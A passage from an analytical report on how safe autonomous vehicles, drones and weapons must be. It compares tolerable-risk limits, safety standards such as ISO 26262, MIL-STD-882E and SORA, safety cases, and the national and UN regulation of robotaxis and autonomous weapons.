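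Neither slope handles level 5 well, because nobody can say how large N might become if the destruction continues. Some F–N limits have a cut-off, a number of deaths that the activity must not be able to cause at any frequency. HSE likewise thinks society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood". This works better as a rule about design than as a literal ban, which would rule out almost everything because any machine has some extremely small chance of causing a disaster. For example, a weapon that carries two munitions and shuts down after ten minutes can't go on killing for a day, whatever its software does.

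### Better than the average driver

Robotaxi companies often argue that their cars are safe enough if they cause less harm than human drivers would over the same distance, which engineers call a positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen accept this as one consideration but object to using it alone, because a good average can hide three kinds of problem.

Driverless cars may kill people who would have survived with human drivers. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 70 car occupants and 30 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 30 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 80, but 20 more pedestrians would die, and pedestrians get little benefit from the cars.

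Autonomous cars may also drive negligently. A human who runs a red light and kills someone can't defend himself by pointing to years of careful driving. Similarly, the American regulator NHTSA looks for particular defects and has not usually asked whether a vehicle is safer on balance. One recall concerned a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which is illegal however safe the system is on average.

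Finally, the risk may fall mostly on one community. Of 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 (15%) were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. That share is worrying, but the district is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls. Without knowing how many emergency calls and robotaxi trips each district had, we can't tell whether the cars performed worse there or encountered fire engines more often.

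The main argument against waiting for safer driverless cars is that more people would die in the meantime. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving and were 20% safer than people, each year of waiting would mean about 800 more deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in most of the futures it modelled, and in some the difference was more than half a million lives over several decades. The cars have to keep improving after their release for the gains to be that large, and a terrible early accident could turn the public against them.

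The two sides disagree less than it appears. The reply is a strong argument against keeping driverless cars off the road until they are nearly perfect, but a much weaker one against requiring a company to fix a known fault, because the company can usually do that while most of its cars keep driving. When Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 to fix how they handled closed lanes, they could still drive on city streets. A regulator can therefore require a good average safety record and also act against specific dangerous behaviour, with fairly little delay.

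### How safe people want driverless cars to be

Surveys suggest that the public wants driverless cars to be much safer than human-driven ones. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people in China which levels of traffic risk they would accept. Some respondents judged human-driven cars and others judged driverless ones. Driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe to be equally tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current traffic risk.

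Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which would make its cars more than five times as safe on that measure, but its record can't yet support a similar claim about deaths. Demonstrating a hundredfold reduction in deaths would take billions of miles of driving.

Part of the explanation is that people overrate their own driving. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that Americans tend to think they drive more safely than average, so a car only a little safer than average seems to them like a step down. DNV GL notes that people also accept higher risks when they feel in control, as in driving or some sports, and expect the authorities to be strict when they have no control.

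Dutch flood engineers have put numbers on this. In the formula that TU Delft describes, the highest tolerable chance of death is 1 in 10,000 a year multiplied by a factor for how voluntary and beneficial the activity is:

| Activity | Factor | Tolerable chance of death per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain climbing | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Riding a motorcycle | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Driving a car | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
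| Living behind a flood defence | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Living near a factory | 0.01 | 1 in a million |

The engineers derived the factors from accident statistics, assuming that people find existing risks acceptable. That assumption is doubtful, since people may put up with a risk because they can't change it.

Bolbot and colleagues make a similar distinction for their crewless barge, with a maximum risk of 1 in 1,000 a year for people who benefit from it and 1 in 100,000 for people who don't. A robotaxi passenger is fairly similar to the driver in the table, but a pedestrian is more like somebody who lives near a factory. The factory limit would be very strict for pedestrians. Cars in the United States kill more than 7,000 pedestrians a year, or roughly one person in 50,000, which is about 20 times that limit.

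### Weapons and people who never agreed to the risk

For weapons, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues (2025), in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose a risk matrix. Assessors begin with four things: the hazard itself, such as a large warhead; who or what is exposed to it; how vulnerable they are, for example because they can't leave the area; and the available responses, such as remote deactivation. They then estimate severity and likelihood and read off a rating:

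| Severity | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

It is useful that assessors can count a lack of evidence against a weapon. If they think the chance of attacking a wrong target is below 20% but have little evidence for this, they can treat it as if it were in the next band up, which raises the rating for serious harm from negligible to high.

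The matrix is only an illustration, and its bands are far too wide for rare accidents. A weapon with a 15% chance of serious harm is rated "negligible". The bands also have no unit of time. A 15% chance per mission becomes about 80% over ten missions, which changes the same weapon's rating to "extreme". An army would need much finer bands at the low end, with a rate per mission or per hour, as in aviation.

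The rating alone doesn't settle whether a weapon is tolerable. Blanchard and colleagues would also weigh the harm against the military benefit, using a formula from legal theory:

W = (I × Wx) / (C × Wy)

I is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers. C is how important the competing interest, such as national security, is in this case. Wx and Wy are the general weights the community gives to the principle and the competing interest. A high result favours protecting the principle. Suppose the weights are equal and I is 4. If C is 2, the result is 2 and the principle should take priority. A government that feels threatened might set C at 16, which lowers the result to 0.25. Whoever chooses C therefore largely decides the outcome. These numbers are only illustrative, as Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign any because people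 could see them as arbitrary.

They therefore want a forum of armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to set the limits on behalf of the international community, though they admit it is hard to say who belongs to that community. A worse difficulty is that the people exposed to a weapon are often the enemy's civilians, who have not agreed to the risk and get nothing from it. The government that accepts the risk for them is trying to defeat their own government.

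No army could keep the risk to civilians near a battle below one in a million a year, although the peacetime reasoning used for factories would give them the strictest limit of all. HSE accepts that what is tolerable may differ in peace and war. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but it sets no numerical limit. Some philosophers of war go further and argue that soldiers must accept more danger to reduce the danger to civilians. With an uncrewed weapon there may be no soldier to take that risk, but an army can still accept other losses, such as losing more drones because they hold fire when a target is unclear.

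A more practical test is whether an autonomous weapon harms fewer civilians than the weapon it replaces. Even an enemy's civilians would have reason to prefer the safer weapon. But the comparison has to cover the whole war, because an army can more easily strike often with a cheap weapon that keeps its operators out of danger. If the weapon kills half as many civilians per strike but the army makes three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by 50%.

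## What safety assurance should require at each level

A limit on risk is useful only if someone can show that a machine stays within it. Collecting that evidence takes time and money, so engineers examine an airliner far more closely than a delivery robot. Several official schemes require more work when a possible failure is more severe, but they make little or no distinction between a failure that could kill one person and one that could kill fifty.

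### Integrity levels for cars

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard for severity from S0 to S3, exposure (how often the car is in the situation) from E0 to E4, and controllability (how easily the driver or somebody else could prevent the harm) from C0 to C3. They then use a table to assign an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. If no rating is zero, the table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

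Suppose a fault could make a power-steering motor suddenly turn a car towards oncoming traffic on a country road. A head-on collision could well be fatal, so the severity is S3. Cars spend more than a tenth of their time on such roads, so the exposure is E4. If the motor is weak enough for at least 99% of drivers to hold the wheel against it, the controllability is C1. The total is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which corresponds to ASIL B. In a car without a driver, nobody can hold the wheel, so the controllability becomes C3 and the same fault requires ASIL D.

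ASIL D requires stricter design and test methods and an assessor from outside the department that built the system. It also limits dangerous random hardware failures, such as a burnt-out chip, to one per 100 million hours, a tenth of the rate for ASIL B. For software errors, the standard prescribes ways of working instead of a maximum rate.

The limit applies to one car. If 4,000 robotaxis each drive 16 hours a day, the fleet covers about 23 million hours a year, so a function that only just meets the limit will fail somewhere in the fleet about once every four years. The exposure rating can also understate a danger to many people. An earthquake that stalls every robotaxi in a city is very rare, so an engineer would give it E1. Even with S3 and C3, the total is 7, which means ASIL A, the least strict level.

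### Software control in military systems

MIL-STD-882E, which the Pentagon writes into contracts, combines severity with how much control the software has. The result is an index, with 1 the strictest:

| What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, and nothing can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Acts alone, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
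| Issues commands that a person or another system has to complete | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Supplies information for decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they can also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests.

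This is a sensible way to treat autonomy, because software that can kill before anyone has time to intervene gets the closest inspection. The standard is weaker on software that advises a person. If software marks a water tanker as a missile launcher and an officer decides whether to strike, an engineer could put the software in the bottom row, at index 3, and nobody would have to read the code. But the standard puts software in the second row if its display requires an immediate response from the operator. An officer with twenty seconds to decide is close to that situation, so the stricter second row is the better choice. The table also has no severity column above "catastrophic", which includes accidents that kill one person, so it doesn't distinguish one death from many.

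### People under a drone

Civil aviation authorities use SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment) for drone flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but don't need an airliner's certification. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, published version 2.5 in 2024. The method starts with the number of people a crash could hit.

Suppose a delivery drone is 2.5 metres across and flies at up to 30 metres per second over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre. SORA gives it a ground risk class of 6, which a good parachute lowers to 5. If the chance of meeting other aircraft is low, the flight then needs assurance level IV on a scale from I to VI, compared with V without the parachute. Over farmland with 30 people per square kilometre, the same drone would be in class 4 and need only level III. Each higher assurance level means that the operator may lose control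 of the drone roughly a tenth as often. An operator can simply declare that it meets the least demanding requirements, but an outside body has to check that it meets the most demanding ones.

SORA has a separate requirement for containment. The more crowded the neighbouring area is, the stronger the evidence must be that a faulty drone cannot fly there. For example, an operator flying over an empty field beside a football stadium must also account for the stadium.

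SORA does more to distinguish one death from many than ISO 26262 or MIL-STD-882E, because it counts people. But its target is an average of less than one death on the ground per million flight hours, and one crash every 20 million hours that kills 20 people gives the same average as one death every million hours. SORA also excludes drones that carry weapons.

British regulators use a looser principle. One expectation at the workshop reported by Abeywickrama and colleagues was that the amount of evidence should match the complexity of the robot's function. Complexity is a poor guide to how severe an accident could be, because a simple machine can be deadly. Guidance from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British engineers' network, is closer to what the risk of severe accidents requires. It suggests different techniques for meeting its safety objectives depending on how critical the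 system is, and includes an example with two levels of criticality.

### How a safety case works

All these schemes set how rigorous the engineering work must be, but someone still has to explain, in a safety case, why the results show that the machine is safe. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (University of York, version 1.1, July 2026), describes how to build a safety case. A company with a pavement delivery robot would use the guidance roughly as follows.

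The company first describes where the robot will work, what it may decide for itself and what it will encounter, such as kerbs, dogs and rain. The company then looks for hazardous scenarios, including ones in which nothing breaks but the robot makes a bad decision. Next, the company writes a safe operating concept, which sets out how the robot must behave to control those hazards. For example, the robot might have to slow to walking pace within three metres of a dog.

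Engineers turn the concept into requirements for the whole robot and then for its parts, and at each step they look for new ways the design could fail. They also have to show what the robot does outside its intended conditions. If the pavement ices over, for example, the robot must detect this and respond in an acceptably safe way. Finally, the company tests whether the robot meets the requirements.

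Hawkins and colleagues add a second kind of argument, about confidence. For instance, the company has to explain why anyone should believe that its list of hazards is complete. It could report how many new hazards it found in each month of trials. If it still found five in the last month, the list is probably incomplete, however well the robot handles the hazards already on it.

SACE leaves out three matters that are especially important for severe accidents. It relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe". It doesn't cover monitoring after a robot enters service. And it deals with one autonomous system at a time, so it doesn't cover the extra risks of several working together. A company could therefore follow SACE fully without considering what happens when a thousand robots receive the same faulty update.

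UL 4600 fills the gap on monitoring with safety performance indicators. Each one measures whether a claim in the safety case is still true, which makes near misses useful as evidence. Suppose a company claims its robot detects a dog's lead at dusk in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters. If the logs show only 995 detections, the claim is false even if nobody has fallen, and the company has to improve the robot or restrict its hours.

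There is still little proof that better safety cases lead to fewer accidents. Several projects have applied the Safety Critical Systems Club's objectives, but the club says these have a stronger basis in theory than in practice and does not yet consider them "proven through use".

### Can a safety case be trusted?

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them want the machine approved. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that anyone who sets out to prove a system safe will notice the supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She wants engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe. The definition that Hawkins and colleagues adopt requires a "compelling" case, but a skilled advocate could write one for an unsafe machine.

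The worst known example is the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. A public inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Almost everybody involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

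Supporters of safety cases reply that an independent reviewer should catch such failures, and UL 4600 requires an independent assessment. Independence is necessary but doesn't ensure a good review. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had signed off the work without checking it properly. The reviewer also needs the raw test data, enough time, and a fee that doesn't depend on the conclusion. Requiring the reviewer to report the strongest evidence that the machine is unsafe would help, because somebody would then have to look for it.

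The regulators and assurance bodies at the British workshop also demanded that the part of a robot that keeps it safe be independent of its AI. This is useful because a reviewer can understand a simple circuit that cuts the power far more easily than a trained network, so fewer safety claims depend on persuading the reviewer.

### Who approves driverless vehicles

Governments differ most on whether anyone outside the manufacturer has to approve a car before it drives. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving that would require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, a safety case, track and road tests, and monitoring of cars in use. A car would have to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a vote on the draft for June 2026, and new UN vehicle rules usually take effect at least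 six months after adoption. The EU has had its own approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. They mention one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible target.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also measures cars against careful and competent human drivers, a stricter standard than the average driver. A company must take legal responsibility for how its car drives. The government can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, and independent inspectors will investigate incidents. The Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if somebody then dies or is seriously hurt. This offence is a good answer to the worry about persuasive safety cases. The government planned to permit pilot services from spring 2026 and introduce the full system in the second half of 2027.

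The United States does not require federal approval before autonomous vehicles are used. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the safety standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect. A company whose design doesn't meet a standard, for example because the car has no steering wheel, can ask for an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would review a company's safety case. A 2026 bill in the House of Representatives, the SELF DRIVE Act, would make safety cases compulsory. States impose some limits that federal rules lack, as when California barred Waymo from its freeways.

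The American approach lets companies start sooner, and Waymo has shown that a company can keep its injury rate low under it. But it depends on regulators finding faults after the cars are on the road. That is tolerable if a fault causes minor crashes first, but much less so if the first sign could be an accident that kills many people. None of these regulatory systems has a separate test for how many people a whole fleet could kill in one event.

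### How the Pentagon approves autonomous weapons

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. Its stated aim was to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, according to FAS, an association of American scientists. The January 2023 version requires realistic testing against an opponent who adapts. A weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further instructions from its operator.

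Ordinary weapons go through tests and management reviews. Many autonomous weapons also need a review by senior officials before development and again before use, according to MilitarySpot. Exemptions include supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 would probably have been exempt. This exemption makes sense because supervised weapons have a fairly good record and a crew can switch them off, but it depends on whether an operator is present and doesn't account for how many people a mistake could kill.

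The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires yearly reviews. The deadline passed on 3 September, so the directive may already have changed. A week after President Trump signed the memorandum, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) warned in a letter that a hurried revision might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to use their own judgement. A yearly review is a good idea for technology that changes this fast, provided it can tighten the rules as well as loosen them.

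According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum also requires companies and other bodies to get approval before disabling or modifying any AI system that American forces depend on. This should prevent a supplier from sending an untested update to every weapon overnight. But it could delay an urgent repair when a supplier discovers a fault that many weapons share, so the Pentagon needs an official who can approve such repairs within minutes.

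CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive's definition is too narrow because it focuses on the drone that carries the explosives. CSIS would also include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This would bring many advisory systems under the stricter rules. That seems justified where an officer has no time to check the advice, but applying the rules to every map display would overload the senior reviewers.

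The gap may soon matter more. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. It also says AI-enhanced decisions need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. Two bills in Congress would put requirements into law. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) would set design and safety requirements, and the U.S. Congress' *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) concerns human responsibility for such systems.

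### Legal reviews and operational tests

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires its members to check whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but carries out such reviews under its own policy. Only a minority of countries are known to have a formal review procedure.

A legal review is different from a safety test. Lawyers can conclude that an army could lawfully use a drone against tanks in open desert, but they need engineers to tell them how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank. A legal review also covers only one version of the weapon. If an update changes how the software recognises tanks, the old error rates no longer apply, and neither does a legal opinion that relied on them.

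Operational testing should supply the figures. In these tests, soldiers rather than the contractor's engineers use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as possible. Congress created an independent Pentagon office in 1983 to oversee the tests and report on them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut that office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its use of contractors, saying that much of its work duplicated what others did. The armed services still run their own tests, but they also want the weapons, so they have an interest in good results. The cut came as software was making weapons harder to test. With about half its former staff, the office will find it difficult to read the evidence closely, which the Nimrod's reviewer failed to do.

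### The experts' text in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the report at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

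The report's elements for a possible agreement confirm that the law of war applies and require human judgement and control. They also require that users be able to understand how a weapon will behave and what effects to expect in different circumstances. Other elements cover responsibility and reducing risks at every stage of a weapon's life. These are sensible principles for preventing accidents, but engineers can't test a weapon against them until someone adds numerical criteria and test methods.

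The experts also agreed on a working description of an autonomous weapon. According to another transcript from the United Nations, it covers systems based on what they are "capable of", regardless of what their designers intended. An air-defence gun with an automatic mode therefore counts even if its crew normally aims it. The description makes an exception when people have picked out a specific group of targets themselves. A missile may fall outside the description if it chooses among tanks in a column that an officer has identified, but it falls inside if she sends it to look for any tanks in a valley.

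Countries accepted the text for different reasons. Austria said that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Türkiye joined on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and does not require constant human control, and said the work should not lead to a binding treaty. A few weeks earlier, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) said the draft elements captured much of what the group had discussed, but the ICRC still wanted to add prohibitions.

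### The decision of November 2026

The full conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. It agreed that the experts would "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Because one country can block a decision, the result in 2028 could be a treaty, voluntary guidelines or nothing.

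Supporters of a treaty had wanted much more. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the experts' text. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, and around 100 supported binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate, arguing that armies would otherwise come to depend on these weapons before any rules existed.

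The Red Cross would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict and those that target people directly. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, according to its working paper as summarised by ICRC (2026). That limit would have made the drone attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia illegal, whoever was buying fuel there. Red Cross official Cordula Droege spoke of "red lines that should never be crossed", according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*.

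Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. The United States also opposed a binding agreement. At the previous review conference in 2021, its delegation preferred a non-binding text, which it said would help clarify the law and promote responsible behaviour, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The American argument is better, because governments can agree on guidelines faster than on a treaty and revise them more easily. But a government under attack can also ignore guidelines more easily, and careless users are the most likely to ignore them.

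### Hard limits or a ban at level 5?

Safety is hardest to assure at level 5, because no army can fly enough test missions to show that endless destruction is rare enough. Peacetime tests also leave out the enemy, who will look for ways to confuse the weapon.

Hard limits are useful because they reduce what engineers have to prove. If a timer disarms a drone after 20 minutes, an inspector needs to test only the timer, which works the same over a desert as over a city. The timer has to be separate from the targeting software, or one fault could disable both.

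Governments have already accepted such a limit for mines. Under a 1996 protocol to the CCW, at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 of all the mines scattered still works after 120 days. A manufacturer can check those figures by testing a few thousand mines.

Supporters of a ban would go further than setting limits, because a commander can always launch more drones. They can cite the precedent of blinding lasers, which governments prohibited in 1995 before any army had used them widely. A ban is also simpler to state than a table of limits.

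Both measures have drawbacks. A timer could disarm a ship's guns in the middle of a missile attack, and a ban might take away a weapon that would have hit fewer civilians than artillery. Compliance is also hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but an army can make a piloted drone autonomous with an update and reverse it before the next inspection. Countries that obeyed a ban might then face an enemy that didn't. Countries can also abandon a ban when they fear an attack by a stronger neighbour, as Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland did in 2025 when they decided to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines because of Russia.

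These objections apply less to hard limits than to a general ban. Engineers can set limits to suit the weapon, such as a long timer for a ship's guns, which the crew can reach, and a short one for a drone without a radio link. Armies are also less likely to cheat on limits, since a weapon out of control may kill their own soldiers. A ban is easier to justify where no useful limit exists, as with a machine that can order a nuclear launch, or a reusable armed drone that searches for people, can't be recalled and has no fixed end to its mission.

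### Requirements for each level

The table sorts machines by how severe their accidents could be. Each level includes the requirements in the rows above it and adds more. R marks an existing rule or standard, often from only one country or industry. P marks a published proposal, and I marks an inference from the accidents and arguments in the earlier sections.

| Level | Evidence before use | Limits built in | Who approves | Monitoring | What triggers suspension |
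|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no injury | List of hazards and basic tests (I) | Low speed and weight, off switch (I) | The operator (I) | Regular totals of minor events (P) | An event that could have been far worse (I) |
| 2: injury | Risk assessment, measured stopping distance (R, industrial robots) | Fence, or sensors that stop the machine in time (R, industrial robots) | The manufacturer, by declaration (R, most EU machinery) | Reports of severe injuries (R, US workplaces) | The same fault injures someone after a repair (I) |
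| 3: one to nine deaths | Audit, track and road tests (R, EU); independent review of the safety case (P, US) | Stated operating conditions and a safe stop (R, EU) | A public authority (R, EU and California) | Crash reports (R, US); dangerous violations without a crash (I) | Imminent hazard, even without a crash (R, California); a death whose cause is unknown (P) |
| 4: ten or more deaths | Analysis of faults and triggers that many machines share (I) | Staged updates, and a cap on how many machines one command can reach (I) | A public authority, after a reviewer has seen the raw data (I); senior officials for many weapons (R, US) | Live counts of errors and stops for each software version (I) | The first accident that points to a shared fault (I) |
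| 5: destruction that continues | Inspection showing that the total possible harm is limited (I) | Limits on time and area (R, US weapons); caps on munitions and weapons launched (I); ban on unpredictable weapons and those that target people (P, Red Cross) | A minister, who cannot waive the limits (I) | A check of what the first group hit before the next launch (I) | Any unintended engagement, for all weapons of that type (I) |

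Of the entries for robotaxis, the trigger at level 4 could cause the most harm. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week. Based on the company's own figures, human drivers covering the same distance would have about 12 more crashes with injuries each week. A regulator should accept those extra crashes if a shared fault could plausibly kill dozens of people, but not if the fault only makes cars brush kerbs. A less disruptive option is often available, such as keeping the cars off one kind of road or returning them to an earlier software version without the fault.
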